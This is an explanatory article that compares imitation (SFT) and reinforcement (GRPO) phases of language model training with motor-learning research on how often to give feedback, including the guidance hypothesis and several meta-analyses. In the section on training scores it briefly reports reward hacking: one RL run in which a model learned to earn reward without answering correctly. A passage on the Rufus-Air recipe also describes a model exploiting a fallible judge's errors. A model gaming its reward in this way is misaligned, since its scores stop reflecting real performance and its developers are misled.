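# What research on feedback in human skill learning suggests about imitation and reinforcement phases in language model training

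## What do imitation and reinforcement phases do, and why compare them with human practice?

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually train such a model in phases, first on a very large body of general text, then on examples of good answers, and then on the model's own attempts, which a program or a judge scores. Training on examples is a form of imitation, and training on scored attempts is a form of reinforcement. Researchers still disagree about how much of each a model needs and in what order.

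Psychologists have studied a related question in people for decades. Someone learning to putt a golf ball can watch an expert, practise alone, or have an instructor report after each putt how far the ball stopped from the hole. Researchers in motor learning, the study of how people acquire movement skills, run experiments on how often to give feedback, when to demonstrate, and what happens once the instructor leaves. A developer planning a training run faces similar choices.

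### One sum, three phases

Take the question "What is 17 + 26?" and follow it through training.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters on general text to raise the probability of each next token given the tokens before it (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) gives the example of a base model that receives a quiz question about the capital of France and continues with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Given our sum, a base model might continue with "43", but it might just as well continue with the next line of the worksheet, "What is 18 + 27?"

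Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the imitation phase. Developers collect questions with expert answers, here perhaps "7 + 6 = 13, write 3, carry 1; 1 + 2 + 1 = 4; the answer is 43", and train the model to make each token of that answer more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the SFT loss:

```
SFT loss = − Σ_t log π(y*_t | x, y*_earlier)
```

Here x is the question, y*_t is the expert's token at position t, y*_earlier is the expert's tokens before it, and π is the probability the model assigns. If the expert's answer had only two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss would be 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92. If training raised both probabilities to 0.9, the loss would fall to 0.21. The model predicts each token from the expert's earlier tokens rather than its own, which is called teacher forcing. A model that tends to omit the carry therefore never has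 to continue from its own mistake in this phase.

Reinforcement learning (RL) reverses that arrangement. The model writes complete attempts of its own, called rollouts, and something scores them. For the sum, a program can compare the final number with 43 and return a reward of 1 or 0. Training then follows the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL term for the model that is acting):

```
policy gradient = E over the model's own rollouts y of [ A(y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]
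```

E means an average, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that makes rollout y more probable. The advantage, A(y), is how much better or worse the rollout scored than some baseline. It determines how far and which way the parameters move, so a negative advantage makes the rollout less probable.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common way to compute the advantage. It takes several rollouts on the same question and uses their average as the baseline:

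```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
```

Suppose the model attempts 17 + 26 four times, gets 43 once and forgets the carry three times, answering 33. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct rollout receives an advantage of +1.73, which applies to every token in it, and each wrong one receives −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each correct rollout would have received +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so an unusual outcome counts for more than an expected one. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. GRPO also caps how far one update can shift the probabilities, but this doesn't change the logic. No one shows the model a worked answer, and a rollout that reached 43 by adding 20 and 23 would earn the same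 reward as one that carried the 1.

### How close the two phases are mathematically

SFT and RL look like different kinds of teaching, but their equations nearly coincide. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, write the gradient of SFT in the form of the policy gradient:

```
SFT gradient = E over the expert's answers y* of [ 1 × ∇ log π(y* | x) ]
```

In SFT, the expert's text replaces the model's own, and every advantage is 1. In RL terms, SFT is off-policy because its text comes from another source, while GRPO is on-policy because the current model produces the text. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the constant advantage as a baseline fixed at zero, so SFT gives every expert answer the same credit whether the model usually fails the question or already solves it. GRPO, by contrast, drops a question from the update once all its rollouts are right.

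Reinforcement can also include a form of imitation. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) splits the GRPO loss for right-or-wrong rewards into two parts. One is the SFT loss, with the model's own successful rollouts in place of the expert's answers. The other makes failed rollouts less likely. Plain SFT has no such term because it trains only on good examples.

SFT can pull on a model harder than "advantage 1" suggests. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own rollouts, so that it can be compared directly with RL. In this form, the reward is 1 for a rollout that matches the expert's text exactly and 0 for anything else, and it is multiplied by a weight of 1/π(y | x). If the model would produce the expert's answer one time in a thousand, that weight is 1,000. SFT can therefore pull hard toward text that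 the model would hardly ever write, and the paper attributes much of SFT's weaker generalisation to this weight. RL on the model's own rollouts has no such pull, because the calculation includes only answers that the model writes.

### Counting successes

Studies in this literature often use two measures of success. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The two can differ widely. A model that always solves half of the questions in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves every question half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@8 is above 99%. Researchers estimate both measures from many samples. The quantum field theory study, for example, generated 100 attempts per problem and repeatedly drew five at random.

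The gap between pass@1 and pass@k helps show what RL has changed. If pass@1 rises while pass@k stays the same, the model has become more reliable on questions it could already solve sometimes. Verma reports that in small-scale runs, RL raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of questions solved in 64 attempts fell by about three.

### The usual order in 2026

Imitation normally comes before reinforcement, an order that goes back at least to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites InstructGPT for the sequence of SFT followed by RL on human preferences. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combination became common for reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 2025.

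*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by a team at Amazon in September 2026, describes a full recipe of this kind. The team trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. They began with SFT, followed by RL on reasoning, coding and instruction-following, then three stages in which the model works with tools, and finally RL against a judge of open-ended quality. The SFT stage makes three passes over 9.01 million examples, all from public datasets. The reasoning stage uses 121,161 questions in mathematics, science and logic puzzles, with 16 rollouts per question, and the coding stage uses 29,405 programming problems, with 64 rollouts each. The team ordered the RL stages so that rewards that are hard to cheat came early and the judge's scores came last, which shortened the time in which the model could learn to exploit a fallible judge's errors.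 Coding RL mainly improved reliability, raising pass@1 on a programming test from 68.6% to 75.9% and pass@8 from 85.1% to 87.4%.

Other developers arrange the later stages differently. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that ends with SFT followed by RL. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) follows SFT and RL with two further stages that align the model with preferences and with a written charter. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines OLMo 2, an open model that is trained on pairs of better and worse answers between SFT and RL. Although SFT usually comes first, the same study includes a variant of OLMo 3 that goes straight from pretraining to RL.

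*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) makes the contributions of the two phases unusually easy to separate, because its experiments reduce the pipeline to one round of SFT and one of RL on a 4-billion-parameter base model. The last column below gives the score after RL on questions of the same kind as those in the test.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.7 | 56.0 | 77.7 |
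| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 18.3 | 52.0 | 58.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 20.1 | 42.7 | 53.8 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 11.9 | 38.4 | 59.5 |
| BFCL v3 (use of software tools) | 29.7 | 50.1 | 59.1 |

SFT accounts for most of the gain in every row. It also used far more data, with 14.1 million examples against 22,056 questions for RL in mathematics. Some of the gain from SFT probably came from learning to answer in a format the grader could read. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would score about 25. The base model scored below that, most likely because it was failing to give readable answers.

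### Four claims about the order

Researchers make four claims about why the convention works and how far to take each phase, and these claims are hard to reconcile.

Many practitioners hold that a model needs imitation before reinforcement can get started. In GRPO, every advantage is zero when every rollout fails, so the model has nothing to learn from. Verma describes a first run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet make a proper attempt at the task. Chang and colleagues credit SFT with producing enough early successes for RL to reinforce, and Jiang and colleagues call SFT essential when a model is unfamiliar with a task or rarely succeeds at it. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) compares RL with and without prior SFT on a task in which a model had to build a small database and then look facts up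 in it. RL from the base model failed, even with extra rewards for the right format, and the model answered from memory instead. RL worked after a short period of SFT. Longer SFT gave a higher starting score but a similar final one.

That last result leads to the claim that too much imitation does harm. Yu and colleagues cite two research groups who found that early SFT checkpoints, which are model states saved partway through training, can be better starting points for RL than later ones. They add that a high score after SFT does not guarantee a good score after RL. *PriFT* (2026) reports that a modified form of SFT produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT, but that the model gained less from the RL that followed, especially on pass@16. The proposed explanation is that the modified training had concentrated probability on a few ways of reasoning, leaving little else to discover during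 RL. Chang and colleagues also started RL from an earlier checkpoint, step 3799 of a 7,112-step run, but they chose it because scores on held-out tests had stopped improving. They do not report that further SFT lowered those scores.

Some researchers want a gradual change from SFT to RL instead of a sharp handover. Yu and colleagues' method, CHORD, shifts weight from the SFT loss to the RL loss on a fixed schedule, while Jiang and colleagues' method returns to expert answers whenever the model's success rate drops below a threshold. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues for keeping the two phases separate. In its experiments with a Qwen model, the RL phase began with a training reward above 80%, a level the mixed-policy methods never reached.

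The most ambitious claim is that rewarding a model's own attempts teaches it things that examples cannot. Verma trained a model on thousands of demonstrations of web search, many of which showed a person searching again after poor results. The model copied the form of the searches, but it ran one, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma argues that nobody can demonstrate every situation in which a second search is worthwhile, and that even a perfect imitator can only equal its demonstrator. RL is said to escape both limits because the model can find a better strategy by chance, which the reward then reinforces. The quantum field theory study gives some support. In a model with 7 billion parameters, RL raised average accuracy on three outside test sets by 5.6 to 5.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 3.3 points for SFT. But that model had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger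 one. Verma's own pass@64 figures also call for caution, because they suggest that RL mostly made existing abilities more dependable.

### What motor-learning researchers measure

In experiments on human skill learning, knowledge of results (KR) is information from outside the learner about the outcome of an attempt. An instructor gives KR by telling a golfer that the ball stopped forty centimetres short. The term excludes what the golfer feels in the wrists during the stroke. Relative feedback frequency is the share of practice attempts after which the learner receives feedback.

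The systematic review *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped* summarises a golf-putting experiment by Gillespie (2003) that illustrates both ideas. The participants were 32 children, about eleven years old, with mild intellectual disability, and each made 50 putts. One group received KR after every putt (a relative frequency of 100%) and the other after every fifth putt (20%). The 100% group putted more accurately during practice, but the 20% group did better when Gillespie tested the children again after 24 hours and after a week. Judging the schedules by practice alone would therefore have favoured the wrong one.

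Researchers distinguish performance from learning because of reversals like this. Performance is what a learner does during practice, while learning is a lasting change in what the learner can do, which nobody can observe directly. A practice score mixes that change with temporary influences, such as fatigue or the immediate help that feedback gives. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warned that procedures which improve performance during training may fail to improve later retention, while others that make practice harder may produce more durable skill. Soderstrom and Bjork's review, *Learning Versus Performance* (2015), concluded that performance in training is often an unreliable index of learning. It can understate learning as well as overstate it, and some early studies found learning where performance had not visibly changed.

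Researchers therefore infer learning from later tests, usually without feedback. A retention test repeats the practised task under the same conditions after a delay. A transfer test changes the task or the conditions. A tired or anxious person may do badly on either test for reasons unrelated to memory, as Human Kinetics' *Fundamental distinctions and definitions in motor learning* points out. The two tests can also give different results. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* compared feedback on 0, 33, 67 and 100% of attempts at a balance task. Only the 67% group improved, both straight after practice and at retention, but all four groups did equally well on a different balance task.

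Whether a training method appears to work can depend on the test used. In *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025) pooled 29 studies with 1,147 participants to see whether people learn better when they choose when to receive feedback. They found no significant advantage during practice but a positive effect in retention and transfer tests. Researchers disagree about why feedback schedules have such effects. One proposed explanation, the guidance hypothesis, is that frequent feedback makes learners depend on it.

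### Why the comparison is worth making

A language model's training scores, like the golfers' practice putts, can be a poor guide to later performance. In one of Verma's RL runs, the training score held at about 0.50 while accuracy on a proper test fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. During SFT, Chang and colleagues saw the training loss drop from 0.42 to 0.34 over the second and third passes through the data, with no corresponding gain on held-out tests.

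The causes in people and models need not be the same. Verma's model had learned to earn reward without answering correctly, and Chang and colleagues' model was being trained on the same examples again. Neither result can be explained by fatigue or overnight forgetting, since a model's parameters stay fixed between the last update and the test. Still, over many years, human experiments have varied the factors in the four claims one at a time: the amount of demonstration, when learners begin making their own attempts, and how quickly help is withdrawn. Their results suggest which comparisons to run on models, but they are evidence about models only where the mechanism behind the human result is also present in training, or where someone has run the comparison on models and found the same thing.

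## Does feedback after every attempt make people learn worse?

When researchers pooled the whole literature, they found no reliable effect of feedback frequency on performance, either during practice or afterwards. Textbooks on motor learning have long taught that feedback after every attempt makes people learn worse. They base this on the guidance hypothesis, which holds that such feedback improves performance during practice but makes learners depend on it, so they do worse once it stops. Several well-known experiments support the hypothesis.

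### How the hypothesis arose

For the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists believed that people needed feedback to improve. McKay (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, traces the subject back to Judd, who reported in 1905 that people practising without knowledge of results (KR) did not improve. By 1961, Bilodeau and Bilodeau considered it established that people improve only with KR and get worse when it is removed. If so, instructors should give as much KR as possible.

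Much of this evidence came from people who were still receiving KR or had only just stopped. In 1962, Lavery kept testing people after KR had ended. They had practised simple movements over several days. One group heard the result after every attempt, another saw a summary after every twenty attempts, and a third got both. The summary-only group did worst in practice but best in the later tests. The group that got both did about as badly in the later tests as the group that heard only immediate results. Since it had seen the same summaries as the summary-only group, the immediate results seemed to have impaired learning.

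Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter generalized from such results in a 1984 review. They argued that KR guides people to the right movement so effectively that they come to rely on it, much as they might rely on an instructor's hand moving their arm. People who get KR after every attempt should therefore do better during practice than people who get it less often, but worse on a delayed test without KR. Researchers call this the reversal effect. McKay compares this shift in thinking to a Copernican revolution, since a schedule that had looked ideal now looked harmful.

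Two experiments became the standard support for the idea that feedback after every attempt makes people learn worse. In one, in 1989, Schmidt, Young, Swinnen and Shapiro had 36 people practise a rapid arm movement that had to take a set time. One group was told its time after every attempt, and the others got a summary of their times after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. The more attempts a summary covered, the larger the errors during practice. On a test two days later, when nobody was told their times, the order reversed and the 15-attempt group was the most accurate.

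In 1990, Winstein and Schmidt had people practise moving a lever back and forth in a set pattern. One group received KR after every attempt. The other received it after half of their attempts on average, often at first and rarely by the end. The two groups performed about equally well during practice, but the second did better on a test without KR the next day. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning* (2007), list 58 participants for this study and an effect of 0.67 standard deviations in favour of less feedback, which is fairly large for psychology. They also point out that another experiment in Winstein and Schmidt's paper found no harm from full feedback.

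### Ways of giving less feedback

Experimenters have reduced feedback in several ways that withhold different information. The table shows what each would mean for a golfer who makes 50 putts but cannot see where the ball stops.

| Schedule | When the golfer hears about a putt | Putts the golfer hears about |
|---|---|---|
| Full | After every putt | 50 |
| Fixed reduced | After every second putt | 25 |
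| Faded | After four of the first five putts, falling to one of the last five | 25 |
| Summary | After every fifth putt, for all five together | 50 |
| Bandwidth | Only when the ball stops more than, say, 20 cm from the hole | Depends on the golfer |

Fixed and faded schedules leave some attempts without any report. If the number of attempts stays the same, halving the relative frequency also halves the number of reports, so the experiment compares less information with more. A summary delays the information but gives all of it. Bandwidth feedback gives some information even through silence, because a golfer who hears nothing knows that the putt was good enough. It also fades automatically as the golfer improves, because fewer putts miss by more than 20 cm.

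Marschall and colleagues describe a 1995 golf-putting experiment in which Goodwin and Meeuwsen compared several bandwidths. Participants made 100 putts. One group received KR after every putt, and another only when the error exceeded 10% of the target distance. In a third group the tolerance shrank from 20% to 5% over practice, and in a fourth it grew from 0% to 20%. The group with KR after every putt performed best during practice, but the group with the constant 10% limit did best on both the early and late tests that followed, a reversal that the guidance hypothesis predicts.

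Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski (2013) tested this idea in *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill*. Thirty boys of about eleven, all with competition experience, spent sixteen weeks learning a round-off followed by a tucked backward somersault, making 640 attempts each. In one group, coaches corrected every error after every attempt. In the other, they corrected only errors in a few key body positions, such as the take-off and the landing, which 26 experienced coaches had helped to select. Judges scored the second group 6 percentage points higher one day after training and 7 points higher after a week.

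This result is hard to attribute to feedback frequency, however. The coaches gave an average of 5.5 corrections per session in the key-errors group and 7.9 in the other, a fairly modest reduction. The content also differed, because the key-errors group heard only about the errors that mattered most. A boy with eight things to fix may well do worse than a boy with the five most important ones, whether or not either depends on the coach. The experiment supports selecting what to correct, but it didn't test giving the same selected corrections less often.

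### Why frequent feedback might do harm

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms. Papers on the guidance hypothesis often mention them together, but they make different predictions.

**Feedback becomes part of the task.** Someone who has made 100 putts with a report after each one has practised putting with reports. A test without reports is a slightly different task, so they would probably do somewhat worse on it even if they had learned just as much. Marschall and colleagues call this the specificity hypothesis. They favour it over a lasting dependence on feedback because, in most of the subgroups they examined, the advantage of reduced feedback was smaller at least a day after practice than minutes after it. This is what we would expect if people only needed time to get used to performing without reports.

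If this explanation is complete, restoring the feedback should restore the performance. *Divergent effects of pitch feedback on online and offline motor sequence learning* (2025) reports a similar test, although it varied the type of feedback, not its frequency. People practised a sequence of movements while hearing tones that matched the movements, a fixed tone, or random tones. Matching tones helped during training, but on a later silent test the three groups no longer differed significantly. When the tones returned, the people who had trained with matching tones scored 46.3%, against 37.6% and 38.4% for the other two groups. The overall difference between groups was just significant (p = 0.047), but the direct comparison with the fixed-tone group was not (p = 0.063). This is weak evidence that some of what people learn is tied to the conditions of practice.

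**Feedback draws learners' attention away from their own senses.** A golfer can feel that a stroke was too soft before anyone reports that the ball stopped short. With KR after every putt, the golfer has little reason to attend to that feeling and may never learn what a good stroke feels like. On putts without KR, the golfer has to rely on it. If so, the harm is a gap in learning, and it should still be there a day or a week later.

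If people learn worse because they neglect their own senses, an instructor could keep the feedback but have them estimate each error before hearing it. According to McKay, Guadagnoli and Kohl tried this in 2001 and found that people receiving frequent KR learned more when they first had to estimate their errors. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues, 2024) cites a brain imaging study by Ronsse and colleagues in which people trained with either visual or auditory feedback. Visual feedback increased activity in the corresponding sensory areas, and traces of that activity remained after the feedback was removed. With auditory feedback, activity decreased, which Ronsse and colleagues took as a sign that people relied on it less. Dependence may therefore vary with the kind of feedback as well as the amount.

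**Feedback prompts needless corrections.** No one can repeat a movement exactly, so part of every error is random. A golfer who hears "ten centimetres short" will be tempted to hit the next putt harder, even if the last stroke was as good as human control allows.

A little arithmetic shows how costly this could be. Suppose that a golfer aims correctly and that the putts scatter around the hole with a standard deviation of 30 cm. Now suppose the golfer shifts the aim after each putt by the full size of the last error, in the opposite direction. Each new error is then the difference between two random errors:

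```
error on this putt = this putt's random error − last putt's random error
variance           = 30² + 30² = 1,800
standard deviation = √1,800 ≈ 42 cm
```

The golfer's putts scatter 40% more widely than they would with no correction. People do not correct quite so mechanically, but partial corrections also widen the scatter, though by less. Bandwidth feedback would help because it omits small errors, which are mostly random.

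The third mechanism predicts that people with frequent feedback should be less consistent, but there is little sign of this. Marschall and colleagues analysed consistency separately from accuracy and found no significant difference during practice or a day later. Shortly after practice, the people with full feedback were, if anything, more consistent. Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016), in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, also looked for greater variability with full feedback but did not find it.

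Only the second of these mechanisms requires a source of information inside the learner that feedback can displace, and it is not obvious what that source would be in a language model.

### What the pooled experiments show

Support for the guidance hypothesis looked strong partly because of how researchers reported their results. Marschall and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Wulf and Schmidt that compared KR after every attempt with KR after 67% of them. Of its 23 results, six were statistically significant, and only one of those showed the reversal effect. Wulf and Schmidt nonetheless discussed that one result as general support for reduced feedback.

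In 2001, Marschall and colleagues pooled 40 studies. They measured effects in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning that less feedback was better. During practice the effect was −0.21, so people with full feedback performed slightly better. The effect was 0.15 a few minutes after practice, which was not significant, and a significant 0.22 at least a day later. The guidance hypothesis predicts this change from negative to positive, but the effects are small. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.43 for the last figure, which barely excludes zero.

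The studies behind those averages were also unrepresentative. The analysis included only studies that reported enough statistics to calculate an effect, and researchers who found no effect often left those statistics out. Marschall and colleagues counted how many of the excluded studies had confirmed the prediction.

| When researchers measured performance | Included studies: confirmed / did not | Excluded studies: confirmed / did not |
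|---|---|---|
| During practice | 14 / 11 | 4 / 39 |
| Minutes after practice | 11 / 11 | 2 / 26 |
| At least a day after practice | 15 / 10 | 4 / 19 |

On the delayed test, 60% of the included studies supported reduced feedback, compared with 17% of the excluded ones. Two or three more studies with zero effect would have brought the average effects for practice and for the delayed test below 0.2, and the table suggests that far more than three exist. However, counting studies this way is crude because it treats every non-significant result as evidence against the hypothesis, and small studies often miss real effects.

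Later researchers tried to recover the missing numbers for *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, a conference analysis with a plan registered in advance. They found 74 eligible articles, most with missing data. They wrote to the original researchers and, where that failed, measured the results off published graphs. This gave them 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Reduced feedback had an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones.

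The difference between those two numbers matters more than either one alone, because the guidance hypothesis predicts that the advantage of reduced feedback depends on when the learner is tested. Reduced feedback could also work better for reasons unrelated to dependence. The conference analysis tested the change from 0.06 to 0.21 and found that it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.47).

In the largest analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (2021), McKay, Hussien and colleagues screened 1,662 articles and pooled 75 experiments from 61 papers, with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback, whether performance was measured during practice, shortly afterwards or after a delay, and no significant change in the effect between these times. They also estimated how likely the experiments had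 been to detect a real effect, and concluded that the literature was severely underpowered and that robust evidence about feedback frequency is lacking.

### "No reliable effect" and "no effect"

A typical experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest effect, so this result does not prove that feedback frequency doesn't matter. The 75 experiments had about 30 participants each, or 15 per group if there were two groups. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true benefit of reduced feedback were 0.21 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect it less than one time in ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 360 people in each group.

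Small experiments can also make effects look too large. In a study of 30 people, a true effect of 0.21 reaches significance only if it appears at least three times as large as it is. If journals prefer significant results, readers will see many large effects and few of the studies that failed to find one. Either a small benefit or no benefit could have produced the literature that McKay and colleagues found.

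The experiments used different tasks, schedules and learners, and their results varied more than chance would explain, so we can infer little from their average about what would happen in any particular case. A single uniform experiment with the same 2,228 participants would probably have settled the question, since the uncertainty would be less than a tenth of a standard deviation either way.

To show that frequency has no meaningful effect, researchers would have to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then collect enough data to rule it out, as McKay recommends in the thesis. None of these analyses did this for feedback frequency. They do rule out, fairly convincingly, the large and dependable reversal described in textbooks.

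Marschall and colleagues describe their finding of no clear difference as an "exoneration" of instructors who do not comment on every attempt. In most of these experiments, people on reduced schedules received a half or a third as much feedback and did not clearly do worse. Many practitioners already work this way. In *Vibrotactile Feedback Strategies for Trunk-Stabilizing Exercises in a Home-Based Scenario* (2025), an interview study, physiotherapists recommended correcting only some repetitions and reducing the corrections further over time. They wanted patients to depend less on the feedback and develop their own sense of body position, which is the reasoning of the guidance hypothesis.

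### A direct test with golfers

McKay's own golf-putting experiment shows how easily a small study can mislead. Fifty-six people with little golf experience putted at a target 1.83 metres away, from behind a curtain that hid where the ball went. Half received KR after each of 50 practice putts. The other half followed the faded schedule in the table of schedules above, which gave them 25 reports. McKay also let half of each group choose the colour of the ball, to test a separate theory about motivation. The next day, everyone putted without KR, first at the same target and then at a farther one.

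The table gives the average distance from the target in centimetres.

| Group | Before practice | Last five practice putts | Next day, same target | Next day, farther target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KR, chose colour | 55.6 | 20.8 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| Full KR, no choice | 48.7 | 23.1 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Faded KR, chose colour | 32.4 | 20.6 | 31.1 | 54.7 |
| Faded KR, no choice | 39.6 | 26.2 | 34.3 | 52.8 |

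Everyone improved a great deal, and next-day results at the practised target were nearly the same in all four groups, with no sign of a reversal. Across practice and the next day combined, the people with full KR did significantly better, though only just (p = 0.049).

McKay did not trust this result because, by chance, the people with full KR had been much worse before practice. The analysis adjusted for that difference, so their catching up counted in favor of full KR. McKay therefore recruited another 16 people and assigned them by a procedure that tended to even out the starting scores. With all 72 participants included, the advantage of full KR was no longer significant (p = 0.265).

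Magill and Anderson have argued that people may not become dependent on feedback when they can already get the information they need from their own senses. McKay thought this was unlikely to explain the absence of a guidance effect. The curtain hid the outcome, and accuracy improved sharply as soon as KR began, so people were clearly using the KR.

The experiment also appeared in the journal *Human Movement Science*, as *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* (2020). The data are too imprecise to show that the effects are trivial. For the effect of choosing a ball colour, McKay calculated a 90% interval of −0.33 to 0.53 standard deviations. The comparison of feedback schedules used the same 72 people, so its interval should be about as wide, which is wide enough to include a benefit of 0.21 standard deviations for either feedback schedule.

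### Do the task and the learner explain the mixed results?

Some researchers think the average is close to zero because reduced feedback helps in some situations and hurts in others. Wulf and Shea gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2002 review, which argued that principles drawn from simple laboratory skills do not carry over to complex ones. Most of the support for the guidance hypothesis came from tasks such as moving a lever, which people can more or less master within an hour. When Wulf and colleagues had people learn on a ski simulator, frequent feedback worked better. A beginner on the simulator must coordinate many joints and may not be able to make much sense of bodily sensations without help.

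In 2004, Guadagnoli and Lee proposed a more general account, the challenge point framework. It starts from the idea that people learn from an attempt only if it gives them new information, and only as much as they can process. Guadagnoli and Lee distinguish a task's nominal difficulty, which is the same for everyone, from its functional difficulty, which also depends on the learner's skill and the practice conditions. A two-metre putt has the same nominal difficulty for a novice and a professional, but is functionally much harder for the novice.

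In the challenge point framework, more information becomes available as functional difficulty rises, and people learn more until they can no longer take it all in. Beyond that point, called the challenge point, they learn less. Withholding feedback raises functional difficulty. This should help someone who finds the task easy, because it moves practice closer to the challenge point. But it pushes someone who is already struggling past that point, so they should get frequent feedback. The framework therefore predicts that the best feedback schedule changes as a learner improves, which is also a reason to reduce feedback gradually.

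The experiment by Fujii and colleagues fits this account. They had 20 blindfolded people learn to reach for a target with an unfamiliar arm movement, similar to a hook punch in boxing. A tone grew louder as the elbow and shoulder strayed from the intended path. Ten people heard the tone on all 100 practice attempts, and ten heard it on every other attempt. The groups did not differ significantly during practice, but those who had heard the tone on every attempt followed the path more closely in tests without it, both on the same day and the next. Some participants described the task as very demanding, and Fujii and colleagues suggest that more feedback helped mainly because the task was complex.

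The timing and content of the feedback could also explain the result. The tone sounded during the movement and described its form, whereas most experiments on the guidance hypothesis give feedback on the outcome afterwards. The use of sound may also matter, given the imaging results of Ronsse and colleagues. With ten people in each group, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

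Marco-Ahulló and colleagues reached a different conclusion with their balance task, in which 60 people trained on a seesaw with visual feedback. Only the group that received feedback on 67% of attempts improved significantly, so they recommend that frequency and see their results as support for the guidance hypothesis. But the four groups did not differ significantly from one another in any of the three testing sessions, and a significant improvement in only one group is weaker evidence than a difference between groups. They also chose their sample size by assuming an effect of 1.3 standard deviations, about six times what the conference analysis found on delayed tests.

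Task complexity does not explain other results. A backward somersault is a complex skill, yet the gymnasts who received fewer corrections did better. The content of feedback may matter as much as the difficulty of the task. McKay describes work by Wulf and colleagues in which less frequent feedback was better when it directed attention to the learner's own body, but more frequent feedback was better when it directed attention to the movement's effect. The same pattern appeared in children learning a soccer throw-in. The simplest form of the guidance hypothesis does not predict this, though McKay notes that these experiments gave feedback on the form of the movement, not its outcome.

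Children might need more feedback than adults because they have less experience interpreting their own movements. In *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped*, van der Veer, Verbecque and colleagues (2022) found 13 studies of children, eight of them about how often to give feedback, and rated all 13 as low in quality. The evidence on accuracy was mostly conflicting or absent. There was limited evidence that feedback after every attempt led to better movement quality on later tests. The finding that children with intellectual disability putted better after feedback on every fifth attempt is therefore one of several conflicting results.

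Pooled analyses give these explanations mixed support. Marschall and colleagues found the reversal only in laboratory tasks, where the advantage of reduced feedback after a day or more was 0.38, and found no consistent pattern in sports tasks. The reversal was also clearest when people had made more than 90 practice attempts, with an advantage of 0.55 on the delayed test, which would make sense if dependence on feedback takes time to develop. But these subgroups are small, some with as few as three studies, and the reversal was more evident in studies they rated as poor than in those they rated as good. McKay and colleagues analyzed a much larger set of experiments, and none of the features they tested significantly explained why results varied so much.

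So the challenge point framework is plausible, but the experiments it is meant to explain mostly haven't tested it. Few studies measure difficulty independently of the results. Without such a measure, researchers can decide that a task was hard because more feedback helped, and almost any result can be made to fit the framework. A fair test would set the difficulty levels in advance, vary both difficulty and the feedback schedule, and use far more than 30 people.

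### Letting learners choose

If the best schedule depends on the person and changes with practice, the learner may be better placed than the instructor to decide when feedback would help. In experiments on self-chosen feedback, learners in one group ask for KR when they want it. Each is paired with a learner in a second, "yoked" group, who gets KR after the same attempts but doesn't choose when.

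Researchers disagree about why choice might help. In Wulf and Lewthwaite's OPTIMAL theory (2016), choice motivates people by satisfying a need for autonomy. On this view even an irrelevant choice should help, which is why McKay let some golfers pick a ball colour. Others think choice helps because people can ask for feedback when they most need it, for instance when they are unsure how an attempt went. A yoked partner gets feedback on the same schedule, which may not match when they need it.

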